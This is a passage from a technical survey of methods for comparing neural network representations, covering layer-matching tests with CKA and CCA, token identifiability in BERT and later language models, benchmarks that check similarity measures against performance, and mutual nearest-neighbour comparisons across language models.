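Exact scoring makes sense when each layer changes the activations noticeably, but often a layer doesn't. Raghu and colleagues counted batch normalisation, which rescales each unit, as a separate layer and found that its activations were almost identical to those of the layer before it. CCA is invariant to such rescaling, so it hardly distinguishes the two layers, and small chance differences in training can determine which one is the closest match. Kornblith and colleagues treated each convolution and its normalisation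 as a single layer, which removed this source of error from their test.

Very deep networks have the same problem on a larger scale. When Kornblith and colleagues made a ten-layer network about eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. To check this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added little. In such a network, layers 50 and 51 may be practically interchangeable. The test would still count confusing them as an error, even though the index correctly rated them as alike.

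A score that takes layer distance into account can separate near misses, where a layer is matched to one close to the correct layer, from serious errors. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) reports exact-match accuracy for eight layers, along with the average similarity between layers one place apart, two places apart and so on. If similarity falls steadily with distance, most errors are likely to be near misses.

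However, distance in layers is an imperfect measure of how wrong a match is, because a layer can resemble one two places away more than it resembles its neighbor. In a 62-layer ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues found that the activations after each residual connection resembled one another but not the activations inside the blocks between them. In the Transformers, attention sublayers likewise resembled other attention sublayers more than the adjacent feed-forward sublayers.

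## Recovering a token from its hidden state at each layer

Experimenters can also run the nearest-match test on single tokens inside one model. They take a token's activation at some layer, often called its hidden state, and try to identify the input token at the same position. In a Transformer, every layer adds information from other tokens, so in later layers the activation at the position of "dog" may contain more information about the rest of the sentence than about the word itself.

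Many studies nevertheless assume that such an activation represents its word. Brunner and colleagues list three practices that rely on this assumption. Researchers interpret attention weights, which set how much one position draws on another, as links between words. They add up the attention a position receives over several layers. They also train classifiers to predict a word's properties from its activation. Brunner and colleagues designed their test to check whether the assumption holds in BERT.

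### The procedure

Brunner and colleagues used BERT-base, which has 12 layers, each producing an activation of 768 numbers for every token. A token's input vector is the sum of three vectors encoding the token, its position, and which of two input sentences it belongs to. The researchers ran 408 examples from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) through the model and recorded the input vector and 12 activations for each of the 21,723 tokens.

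For each layer, they fitted a map g from activations to input vectors. A token with input vector x and activation e is identifiable at that layer if

NN(g(e)) = x,

where NN returns the closest input vector in the same example. The token identifiability rate is the share of tokens for which this holds, so it is a top-1 accuracy.

Two maps were tested: a linear map with about 590,000 weights and a small non-linear network with 1,000 hidden units. As a baseline, the activation was looked up without a map. Both cosine and Euclidean distance were tested. In each of ten runs, 70% of the data was used to fit the map, 15% to decide when to stop training, and 15% to test it. All tokens from an example stayed in the same part, so none of the test sentences were used in training.

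### Recovery rates by layer

Brunner and colleagues plot the identification rates for all layers but give figures for only a few points. Without a map, activations stayed close to their input vectors up to layer 4 under either distance measure, and the identification rate then fell steadily. Learned maps recovered many more tokens. With cosine distance, the linear map still identified 93% of tokens at layer 12, and the non-linear map did almost as well.

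Euclidean distance gave lower rates. At layer 11, the non-linear map, apparently trained with Euclidean distance, reached 82%. More data would probably not have helped much, since the rate was already 80% with four fifths of the training set. Brunner and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes a token's identity mostly in the activation's direction rather than its length. The gap between the two distances also means that a rate is only a lower bound on what is recoverable, because a better map or distance may recover more tokens.

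A linear map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 identified 94% of tokens at that layer and did even better on most earlier layers. One plausible reason is that a map trained on layer 12 must learn to filter out a lot of added context, which does no harm at layers with less of it. A map trained on layer 1 has not learned to do this, so it does worse at later layers.

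The map from layer 11 also did badly on layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspect the cause is BERT's second training task, predicting whether one sentence follows another, which uses only a special first token in the last layer. Fine-tuning BERT on two tasks that also use only this token gave some support for this. It made matching activations between the last two layers much less accurate by Euclidean distance, but hardly affected matching by cosine distance.

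### Sentence length and chance

The candidates come from the same example, so random guessing gets one token per example right on average, whatever the example's length. Over a whole dataset, chance accuracy is therefore the number of examples divided by the number of tokens, or one over the average number of tokens per example.

Brunner and colleagues repeated the test on short sentences from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) and on sentence pairs from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI). The curves looked similar, but the rates are not directly comparable across datasets. The last column of the table shows how often any one wrong candidate would have to match better than the true counterpart to produce a rate of 93%, assuming that all examples have the average length and that the wrong candidates are independent.

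| Dataset | Average length | Chance accuracy | Error per wrong candidate at a rate of 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 58 | 1.7% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 39 | 2.6% | 0.19% |
| CoLA | 11 | 9.1% | 0.72% |

A 93% identification rate on CoLA would allow more than five times as many errors per candidate as the same rate on MRPC. At CoLA's error rate of 0.72% per candidate, the identification rate on 58-token examples would be only about 66%. Brunner and colleagues state that MRPC examples average 58 tokens, but their token count gives an average of 53, which would raise chance accuracy on MRPC to 1.9%.

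Many words also occur twice in an MRPC example, because it is a pair of sentences that often mean nearly the same thing. In one pair, "pie", "business" and "fit" appear in both sentences. A map that recovered such a word perfectly but not its position or sentence would choose the right copy only half the time.

Position alone could in principle identify every token, since no two tokens in an example share a position. Brunner and colleagues conclude that BERT does not track tokens by position alone, citing Lin and colleagues' finding that it discards much of its positional information after layer 3. However, the high identification rate on text with many repeated words suggests that some information about position or sentence survives to the last layer. The test therefore measures a mixture of what the word is and where it appears.

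### Harder candidates

A sentence seldom contains many easily confused words. If "is" is the only form of "to be" in a sentence, its activation will probably still be matched correctly even if it encodes that the word is a form of "to be" but has lost which one. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used candidates that would expose this loss.

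The experiment used 100 frequent words, with 1,000 occurrences of each. Each word's set also included 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens whose embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens at the input) were closest to the word's own. For "is", these tokens included "are", "was" and "were". For each occurrence of the chosen word, the test measured what share of the nearest activations, among the 10,000 at the same layer, belonged to the same word.

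Chance is about 10%, because 999 of the other 9,999 activations belong to the right word. Chance on CoLA is similar, but this test is much harder because a wrong candidate is far more likely to be close. The pools also differed between models, since each model's own embeddings determined which tokens were closest.

The score gives partial credit for the share of neighbours that match, unlike top-1 accuracy. Any occurrence of the right word counts as a match, whatever its position. The test also needs no map, because all activations come from one layer. The results therefore can't be compared with the 93% for BERT.

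Voita and colleagues compared three six-layer Transformers with the same design, data and starting weights but different training tasks.

- In a language model trained to predict the next word, token identity faded steadily from layer to layer.
- In the encoder of a translation model, it faded much less.
- In a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden or altered words, it faded at first and returned in the top two layers.

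Estimates of how much information the activations carried about the input token gave very similar curves. The proposed explanation is that training removes information the task doesn't need. A model that predicts the next word can drop details of the current one, while a masked language model must recover the current word at its final layer.

BERT is also a masked language model, but Brunner and colleagues found that identification accuracy in BERT declined gradually with depth, with no comparable recovery. This may be because their test required matching the correct occurrence of a word, so it would miss a recovery of the word's identity without its position. BERT's additional training task may also have contributed, and neither study separates the two explanations.

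### Later language models

No published study appears to have repeated Brunner and colleagues' test on a recent language model using the same search within each sentence. One obstacle is that models such as Llama and Gemma don't add a position vector at the input, so repeated words in a sentence would have identical input vectors and tie in the search.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search. They fitted a linear map for each layer, but searched the whole vocabulary, rather than just one sentence, for the closest match by cosine similarity. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end. Position cannot explain this pattern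 because the targets contain only token vectors.

A token may still be recoverable from the middle layers, despite the low accuracy there. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) recovered the input exactly from activations, without a learned map. Working from the first position onward, they added candidate tokens to those already recovered and ran the model until one candidate reproduced the observed activation. They recovered every token of 100 prompts with GPT-2 Small, and of 50 prompts each with compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method is far more powerful than a linear map because it uses the model's weights and the activations at every position. The dip that Rizwan and colleagues found therefore means that the token is harder to recover with a linear map in those layers.

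Hard candidates also matter in these recoveries. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for an input vector that would reproduce GPT-2's last-layer activation, then looked for the nearest tokens. Most of their errors involved common function words, which have many close neighbours among GPT-2's token vectors. They recovered words that carry more meaning almost perfectly.

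With their standard setting, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, although the average similarity between the recovered and original text was 0.918. Doubling the search steps and testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised the share to 97.5%. They attribute the gain to the wider choice of tokens, but in their own results the extra steps alone raised the share to about 84%.

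An average over all tokens can also hide which tokens lose their identity. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to identify the current and neighbouring tokens from activations in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for the last token of names and of words split into several tokens, but not for other tokens. For example, Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and the last token means little by itself.

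*From Tokens to Words* (2024) suggests that the hidden state of a word's last token can come to represent the whole word. The study split ordinary words into two to five pieces and tested whether the last piece's hidden state identified the whole word. Success increased after layer 4 and peaked around layers 15 to 17. If the hidden state at "astern" has come to represent "northeastern", a test that accepts only the original token counts this as an error, even though the model may have processed the word correctly.

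### Recovering a token and using it

Brunner and colleagues concluded that researchers can associate most of BERT's activations with their input tokens, for example when interpreting attention weights. They were more cautious about treating an activation as equivalent to its word, and ran a further analysis to estimate how much of the word the activation still contained.

This analysis used gradients to measure how strongly an activation responds to small changes in each input vector. Each token's share is the response to that token divided by the sum of the responses to all tokens. The median share of the activation's own token was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share for 30% of activations.

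The map misidentified only about 7% of tokens at layer 12. Comparing the two figures suggests that for at least 23% of tokens, the map found the right token even though another one influenced the activation more. A map can pick out a small trace of the token and ignore everything else. Brunner and colleagues could also recover neighbouring tokens from the same activation, though much less often. Recovering a token from an activation therefore doesn't show that the activation represents only that token.

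Recovering a token from its hidden state doesn't show that the model uses the token's identity. Suppose ten of an activation's 768 numbers encode the token, but all later computations multiply these ten by zero. A linear map could recover every token from them, yet deleting them would leave the output unchanged. Finding out whether a model uses such information requires a causal test, in which the experimenter alters the activation and observes the output.

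Voita and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Zhang and Bowman that untrained recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, preserved word identity better than trained ones, even though the untrained networks had not learned to use that information.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved a more general result for Transformers that read from left to right. If the starting weights are random and the network's operations are sufficiently smooth, two different texts have probability zero of producing exactly the same last-token activation. They treat the distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. Because this function is smooth in the required sense, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that gives the texts different activations rules out the first case, and random weights almost surely fall outside a set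 with no volume. The probability remains zero after training with ordinary gradient descent. Exact recovery is therefore possible in principle both before and after training, so it isn't evidence of what a model has learned to use.

A word can still influence a model's representations when its token's recovery rate is low. Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence lay closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. The models made many of their errors in the middle layers, where the linear map was worst at recovering tokens, so shared wording still influenced the distances there.

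### Applying the test to two models

The map, the nearest-neighbour search and the strict score can also be used to compare two models, where sentence length and hard candidates still affect the result. Searching without a map works in BERT because each layer makes fairly small changes to the activations it receives, but separately trained models usually need a learned map, which may overfit.

Matching tokens between two models can also be a problem, because the models may split text differently. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and Llama-3 about 128,000, so a piece of a word in one may have no counterpart in the other.

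Within one model, some recovery is expected because the later activation is computed from the input. No information passes between separately trained models, so a match between them is better evidence that they represent the input in similar ways.

That similarity may still be trivial. If both models merely preserve each token's identity, a map can use it to match their activations, even if the models process context quite differently. Using many occurrences of the same word as candidates would remove this shortcut, because the word would no longer distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones.

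## Checking similarity measures against known answers

In the 2019 layer test on small image networks, CKA nearly always found the layer in the same position, while measures in the CCA family rarely did. But a measure can find that layer even if its scores don't reflect how the networks behave. From 2021, researchers checked similarity measures against other known answers: how well the compared layers support a task, whether a network has learned anything, and which architecture produced a set of activations.

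### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt argue that researchers had designed similarity measures around conflicting intuitions, and that the measures therefore give contradictory results about basic facts. They propose judging a measure by two properties borrowed from statistical testing. A measure is sensitive if it gives a larger distance when a change affects what a network can do, and specific if it gives a small distance when a change does not. A useful measure needs both properties, since one that gave every pair of layers the same score would be perfectly specific but uninformative.

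They first tested each property on a simple case. For specificity, this was the BERT comparison that PWCCA failed, where it measured a larger difference from changing the starting weights than from even large changes in depth. CKA did better, rating the seventh layers of two models as more similar to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model.

The comparison also included the orthogonal Procrustes distance, a measure from the 1960s that many later studies had overlooked. It rotates or reflects one layer's activations to bring them as close as possible to the other's, then adds up the squared differences that remain. For centred tables of activations, each scaled to a total size of 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2. On the specificity test, it could distinguish layers only when they were four or five places apart.

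The sensitivity test deleted a BERT layer's principal components, which are its directions of variation ordered by size, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original layer. A linear classifier, or probe, measured how well the remaining components predicted whether a film review was positive. A deletion counted as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the usual distance between models with different starting weights. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions and chance was 50%.

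| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe had lost 17 of its 30 percentage points above chance by the time CKA detected the change. CKA gives so much weight to high-variance directions that it barely responds to the loss of small ones. Suppose a layer has two directions with sizes 0.96 and 0.28, so that the smaller one holds about 8% of the variance. After deleting the smaller direction and rescaling, the Procrustes distance from the original is 0.08, or 4% of its maximum, while one minus CKA is only 0.0036, or 0.4% of its maximum. CCA weights all directions equally, which makes it too sensitive to changes in small ones.

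### A benchmark based on performance

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive cases with a benchmark. It scores a measure in four steps.

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or starting weights.
2. Measure how well each one performs on a chosen task, and take the best performer as the reference.
3. For every representation, record the difference in performance from the reference and the distance from it according to the similarity measure.
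4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

A rank correlation of 1 means that representations further from the reference always differ more from it in performance, and 0 means there is no such tendency. Only the order matters, so measures with different scales can be compared. The reference is the best performer because two poor models can make different mistakes, and so have very different representations, even when their accuracy is the same.

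The table gives Spearman rank correlations. The first six rows use BERT models and the last three use ResNet-14 image networks. PWCCA was impossible to compute for the ResNet-14 networks because their layers had more units than there were images.

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and depth | Probe, question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
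| Starting weights and depth | Probe, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Probe, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
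| Starting weights and depth | Probe, 100 image classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Starting weights and depth | Probe, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Starting weights | Accuracy on corrupted images (CIFAR-10C) | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

CKA did best when depth varied, as it does in the 2019 layer test. PWCCA did best for deleted components and for fine-tuning seeds. Procrustes was usually close to the best measure and had the highest average over the language tests, at 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. A correlation well below 1 on a single task is not a serious flaw, because each task tests only one of the many ways in which two networks can differ.

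The HANS row shows a problem with the layer test and the simple specificity test, which both treat variation between seeds as noise. HANS contains sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words. One hundred BERT models with the same pretraining but different random seeds for fine-tuning performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, yet their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference using only activations on ordinary sentences, so some of the variation between seeds reflects behaviour. A measure that ignored differences between seeds could get a perfect score on the layer test and still miss the difference between a model that fails HANS and one that gets some of its pairs right.

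The ranking on HANS also depended on the layer. Ding and colleagues found CKA slightly ahead in layers 6 and 7, with correlations of 0.641 and 0.658, but in layer 12 its correlation fell to 0.192 while PWCCA's reached 0.574. To check whether such gaps could be due to chance, they drew 100 models at random with replacement, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this 2,000 times. CKA was clearly behind only from layer 8 onwards.

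### The challenge set

No measure did well on antonyms, numerical reasoning or corrupted images. Ding and colleagues published these tests as a challenge set for future measures. The language part uses 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. The image part uses 100 ResNet-14 networks and 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and added noise.

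The claim that no measure beat chance fits numerical reasoning best. There, Procrustes and PWCCA showed no significant correlation in seven of eight layers, and CKA showed none in six of eight. For antonyms, the correlations in most layers passed the usual significance threshold, but the calculation treated all 100 models as independent when they shared only ten pretraining runs, which makes a correlation look more significant than it is. On corrupted images, the average correlations were close to zero. For changes in contrast they were negative, at −0.225 for Procrustes and −0.145 for CKA, so networks closer to the reference tended to differ from it more in accuracy.

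Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, whereas it varied widely on HANS, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to capture together. A small distance between two networks on ordinary inputs was weak evidence that they would do equally well on unusual ones.

### When the inputs already resemble one another

Two networks can also receive a high similarity score for a reason unrelated to learning. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will usually produce similar activations in the first layers of any network, trained or not. CKA compares which inputs are similar in one network with which are similar in the other, so it can give a high score simply because both networks received the same photographs.

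In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues compared networks using 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding different large random numbers to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99. The first layers of the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, though this pair should have been far more similar.

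Their correction removes the part of each layer's similarities that the inputs' own similarities can predict.

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of inputs from the raw data, such as the pixels. Call this table K₀.
2. Calculate the same kind of table, K, for each of the two layers.
3. For each layer, find the number α that makes K − αK₀ as small as possible in total squared size. This is α = Σ(K₀ × K) / Σ(K₀²), where the sums run over all pairs of inputs.
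4. Subtract αK₀ from K and keep the remainder.
5. CKA requires tables without negative eigenvalues, which the subtraction can introduce. Remove any negative eigenvalues and rescale the remainder.
6. Calculate CKA from the two corrected tables.

A simplified example with three pairs of inputs, leaving out centring and step 5, shows how much subtracting the raw data's similarities can change the result. Suppose the pairs have similarities of 1, 2 and 2 in the raw data, 2, 3 and 5 in layer A, and 2, 5 and 3 in layer B. The cosine similarity between the two layers' lists is 0.89. For both layers α is 2, and subtracting twice the raw similarities leaves 0, −1 and 1 for layer A and 0, 1 and −1 for layer B. The cosine similarity between these remainders is −1, so the original similarity between the layers came entirely from the raw data.

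The full correction lowered the score of the two random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained and fine-tuned pair from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained and fine-tuned pair now scored higher than the random pair, as expected. The corrected index keeps CKA's invariances.

Cui and colleagues found matching layers across five ResNet-18 networks with both ordinary CKA and CKA corrected for input similarity, so the match is not just a product of similar inputs. But ordinary CKA passed the test even though it rates random networks as nearly identical. A layer test uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it can miss a confound that inflates all their scores if the correct layer still scores highest.

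Comparison with random networks exposes the confound. Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs had a similarity above the upper end of the range for pairs of random networks. When they made the random networks by adding noise to the weights, 94% of the trained pairs exceeded this threshold under ordinary CKA in the second of eight blocks of layers, and none did from the third onwards. Under corrected CKA, every pair exceeded it up to the fourth block, and none did after that. Cui and colleagues suspect that the deeper blocks really do differ, since the two datasets contain different classes of images.

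The correction mattered more when the data varied. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian and measured how far each version moved from the original. A good measure should report a bigger change for a language less like English. They counted a language as less like English if a classifier could tell the two apart more easily. The rank correlation with this expected order was −0.358 for ordinary CKA and 0.924 for corrected CKA. On corrupted images, in a set-up similar to the challenge set but with 50 ResNet-18 networks, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

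The method assumes that input similarity adds to a layer's similarities in a fixed proportion. Adding more complicated terms hardly improved the fit, but the assumption may still fail in deep layers, where the correction helped least. The correction is appropriate for finding out what two networks learned, because it removes similarity inherited from the pixels. It is not appropriate for predicting whether a later layer could use the two networks' activations in the same way, because inherited similarity is as usable as any other.

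### Replacing the brain with a known network

Neuroscientists compare artificial networks with brains in much the same way, and often treat the best-scoring network as the best model of how the brain computes. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested that inference. They first scored a range of image networks against recordings from the visual areas of macaques. The scores differed little between architectures, with a standard deviation of less than 0.03 outside area V1. Either the architectures were all equally good models, or the scoring method could not distinguish them.

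To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the recordings with activations from a known network, the target. The candidates were six networks:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional;
- CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activations back into earlier processing;
- ViT-B/32, a Transformer for images;
- MLP-Mixer-B/16, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

Each target had six candidates, one of which shared its architecture. That candidate had different starting weights from the target, except for MLP-Mixer, where the candidate and target had the same weights. The test was whether the candidate with the highest score had the target's architecture. This is an identification test with architectures as items, and a random guess would be right one time in six.

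Han and colleagues ran the test separately for each target layer, using the best-matching layer of every candidate. They sampled 3,000 units from the target layer because brain recordings also cover only some of the neurons. For the first score, they used linear regression to predict each target unit from the candidate's activations, correlated the predictions with the true values on images not used for fitting, and took the median over units. The second score was CKA. The main experiment used 3,200 images of synthetic objects.

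With linear regression, the right architecture had the highest median for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S had the highest median, which would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that ResNet18 has recurrent connections. For other layers, the right architecture came first, but not by a statistically significant margin.

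With CKA, the right architecture always scored highest, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high, even for MLP-Mixer, where the right candidate differed from the target only in the sampling of units. When Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of 3,000, the right architectures scored clearly higher than the wrong ones.

The identifiability index expresses the margin as the right candidate's score minus the wrong candidates' average, divided by the sum of the two. If the right architecture scores 0.9 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. A good index doesn't guarantee correct identification. If the right architecture still scores 0.9, but one wrong architecture scores 0.91 and the other four score 0.5, the index is 0.21 and the test picks the wrong architecture.

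The index rose with depth and also depended on the images. Synthetic objects, ImageNet photographs and web photographs all gave higher values than textures and noise, which neuroscientists use to study early visual areas. The web photographs gave values at least as high as those from ImageNet, which the networks had trained on. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so its size may explain part of the difference.

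Researchers usually want to identify a general design, such as convolution or attention, and cannot expect the exact architecture to be among their candidates. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 image Transformers with three targets, leaving out each target's own architecture. The table shows the number of layers in which the two families' average scores did not differ significantly.

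| Target | Layers | No significant difference by CKA | No significant difference by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (Transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

The average scores of convolutional networks and Transformers differed in 39 of 54 layers by CKA and in 44 by regression. But scores varied so much within each family that the two families' scores overlapped in almost all layers. A researcher who tried only one network from each family could easily have picked the wrong family.

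In Han and colleagues' tests, both scores identified the true architecture fairly reliably when the data were noiseless and that architecture was among the candidates. Real recordings do not meet these conditions, and the method may already be near its limit, because AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Han and colleagues recommend testing a proposed mechanism directly. For example, a network that processes only small patches of an image should show no interaction between distant parts of the image, which an experimenter can test.

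### Known position and unknown function

There is still a case for identification tests because they have a right answer, while most similarity scores have no correct value to check them against. An index that repeatedly misses the right answer has a demonstrable fault. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) add in *ReSi* that such a test only compares scores with one another, so nobody has to know what a particular score means.

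Klabunde and colleagues point out that the test is only as good as its assumption that layers in the same position resemble each other most. The experimenter knows each layer's position from how the networks were built, but two layers that are both seventh may perform different functions.

Tests based on performance also have limitations, so neither kind of test can replace the other. Two models may make different predictions because of their final classifiers rather than the representations below them. Feng and colleagues (2020) measured similarity by performance alone, using a handful of probes. Ding and colleagues objected that a few tasks can miss real differences, since models with similar probe accuracy on ordinary data often had very different accuracy on unusual data.

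### Tests from 2024 to 2026

The ReSi benchmark combines both kinds. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others use groups of models trained in different ways. A measure passes these if it rates models within a group as more alike than models from different groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels were random, how far the models could rely on a planted shortcut, or how much the training data was altered to make the models robust.

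In the remaining test, Klabunde and colleagues check whether similarity between layers of one network falls as the layers get further apart, rather than matching layers between networks. Unlike the 2019 test, this gives credit for near misses. It still assumes that position determines similarity. The researchers had to allow for connections that skip layers, which can make distant layers more alike than adjacent ones.

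*Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests how well four measures separate families of models. It reports d-prime, which is roughly the gap between scores within a family and scores across families, in standard deviations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which like CKA compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, had the highest d-prime, at 3.95. SoftMatch, which pairs individual units, had 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear prediction 2.02. Linear prediction was also the less reliable score in the experiments with known networks, probably because a flexible map can fit the wrong model nearly as well as the right one.

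Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, propose new versions of CKA. They shift and rescale a layer's table of similarities so that each row sums to 1, then treat the entries as the probabilities of jumping from one input to another. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for several jumps, which describe the arrangement of the inputs on a coarser scale. Multiplying the tables of different layers together gives one table for the whole network. Khandait and Gerken report the best results so far on ReSi's two prediction-based tests for several language and image models, and on Ding and colleagues' benchmark of accuracy on unusual data.

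No measure has yet performed best on every kind of test, so the choice of measure depends on which differences a study needs to detect. Whole-network scores combine several layers before the comparison, so they can help identify an architecture or a training method but cannot show which layer corresponds to which.

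## Comparing nearest neighbours between language models layer by layer

The layer tests described so far mostly compared networks of the same design, where layer 7 of one obviously corresponds to layer 7 of the other. Language models from different companies rarely have such matching layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, while Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and activations of 3,584. An experimenter needs an alignment map to measure the distance between a Llama activation and a Gemma activation.

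Comparing neighbours within each model requires no fitted map, so a flexible map cannot inflate the score, but the comparison loses some information. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent different languages, distinguishes similar geometry from the stronger property that a readout trained on one language also works on the other without refitting. Measures that ignore rotation, including neighbour comparisons, cannot detect this property.

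### Mutual k-nearest neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, defined the version of this measure that most later studies use. If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of input i's k nearest neighbours in the two models, the score for that input is

|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

and the overall score is the average over all inputs. "Mutual" here means that the two models share a neighbour. It doesn't mean that two items are each other's nearest, as in the mutual matches used to build translation dictionaries.

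Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a weak trend towards similarity, even among models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it takes every pair of inputs into account, including unrelated pairs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact degree of difference may not matter.

The mutual k-nearest neighbours score is closely related to CKA, whose numerator is a sum over all pairs of inputs. If the sum includes only pairs in which the second input is among the first one's k nearest in both models, and each such pair counts as 1, the total is the number of shared neighbours. Dividing this total by k times the number of inputs gives the mutual k-nearest neighbours score.

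Counting every shared neighbour as 1 also ignores the neighbours' order. For example, an input's three nearest neighbours, in order, might be p, q and r in model A, and q, p and s in model B.

| k | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | q | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | p, q | q, p | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | p, q, r | q, p, s | 2 | 0.67 |

When k is above 1, an input can get partial credit, such as the 0.67 in the last row. At k = 1 it scores either 0 or 1, as in top-1 accuracy, and the average over inputs is the nearest-neighbour agreement. The example also shows that an input can score 1 at k = 2 even when the two representations disagree about which neighbour is closest.

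On real data the score may depend little on k. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the nearest neighbours of 5,000 nouns in each of eight language models with their nearest neighbours when similarities were averaged over the other seven. The overlap rose only from 0.51 at k = 5 to 0.56 at k = 200, while the overlap expected by chance, k/(n − 1) for n words, rose from 0.001 to 0.04.

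Huh and colleagues describe the measure in two inconsistent ways. Their formula divides the number of shared neighbours by k, but their list of metrics describes the measure as intersection over union, which divides by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets combined. If two models share 7 of 10 neighbours, the formula gives 0.7 and intersection over union gives 7/13, or about 0.54.

Huh and colleagues used the measure to argue that models converge as they improve. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) accept this claim only in part in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. To compare language models with image models, Huh and colleagues scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score, which gives one number per pair of models but doesn't show which layers match.

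### Twenty-four models and every pair of layers

Wolfram and Schein kept the scores for all the layers. They used 24 models with publicly available weights from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. Eight had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. The set included Falcon Mamba, which has no attention mechanism.

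Each model processed the same 2,048 texts, sampled at random from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles. Wolfram and Schein recorded the last token's activation at the end of every layer and found each text's 10 nearest neighbours among the other 2,047 by cosine distance. For each of the 276 pairs of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, this gives a 32 × 42 table of 1,344 scores.

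The choice of the last token may matter. Huh and colleagues also tried it when comparing language models with image models, but they found no strong signal and averaged over all tokens instead. Among language models, the last token was enough to show a clear pattern.

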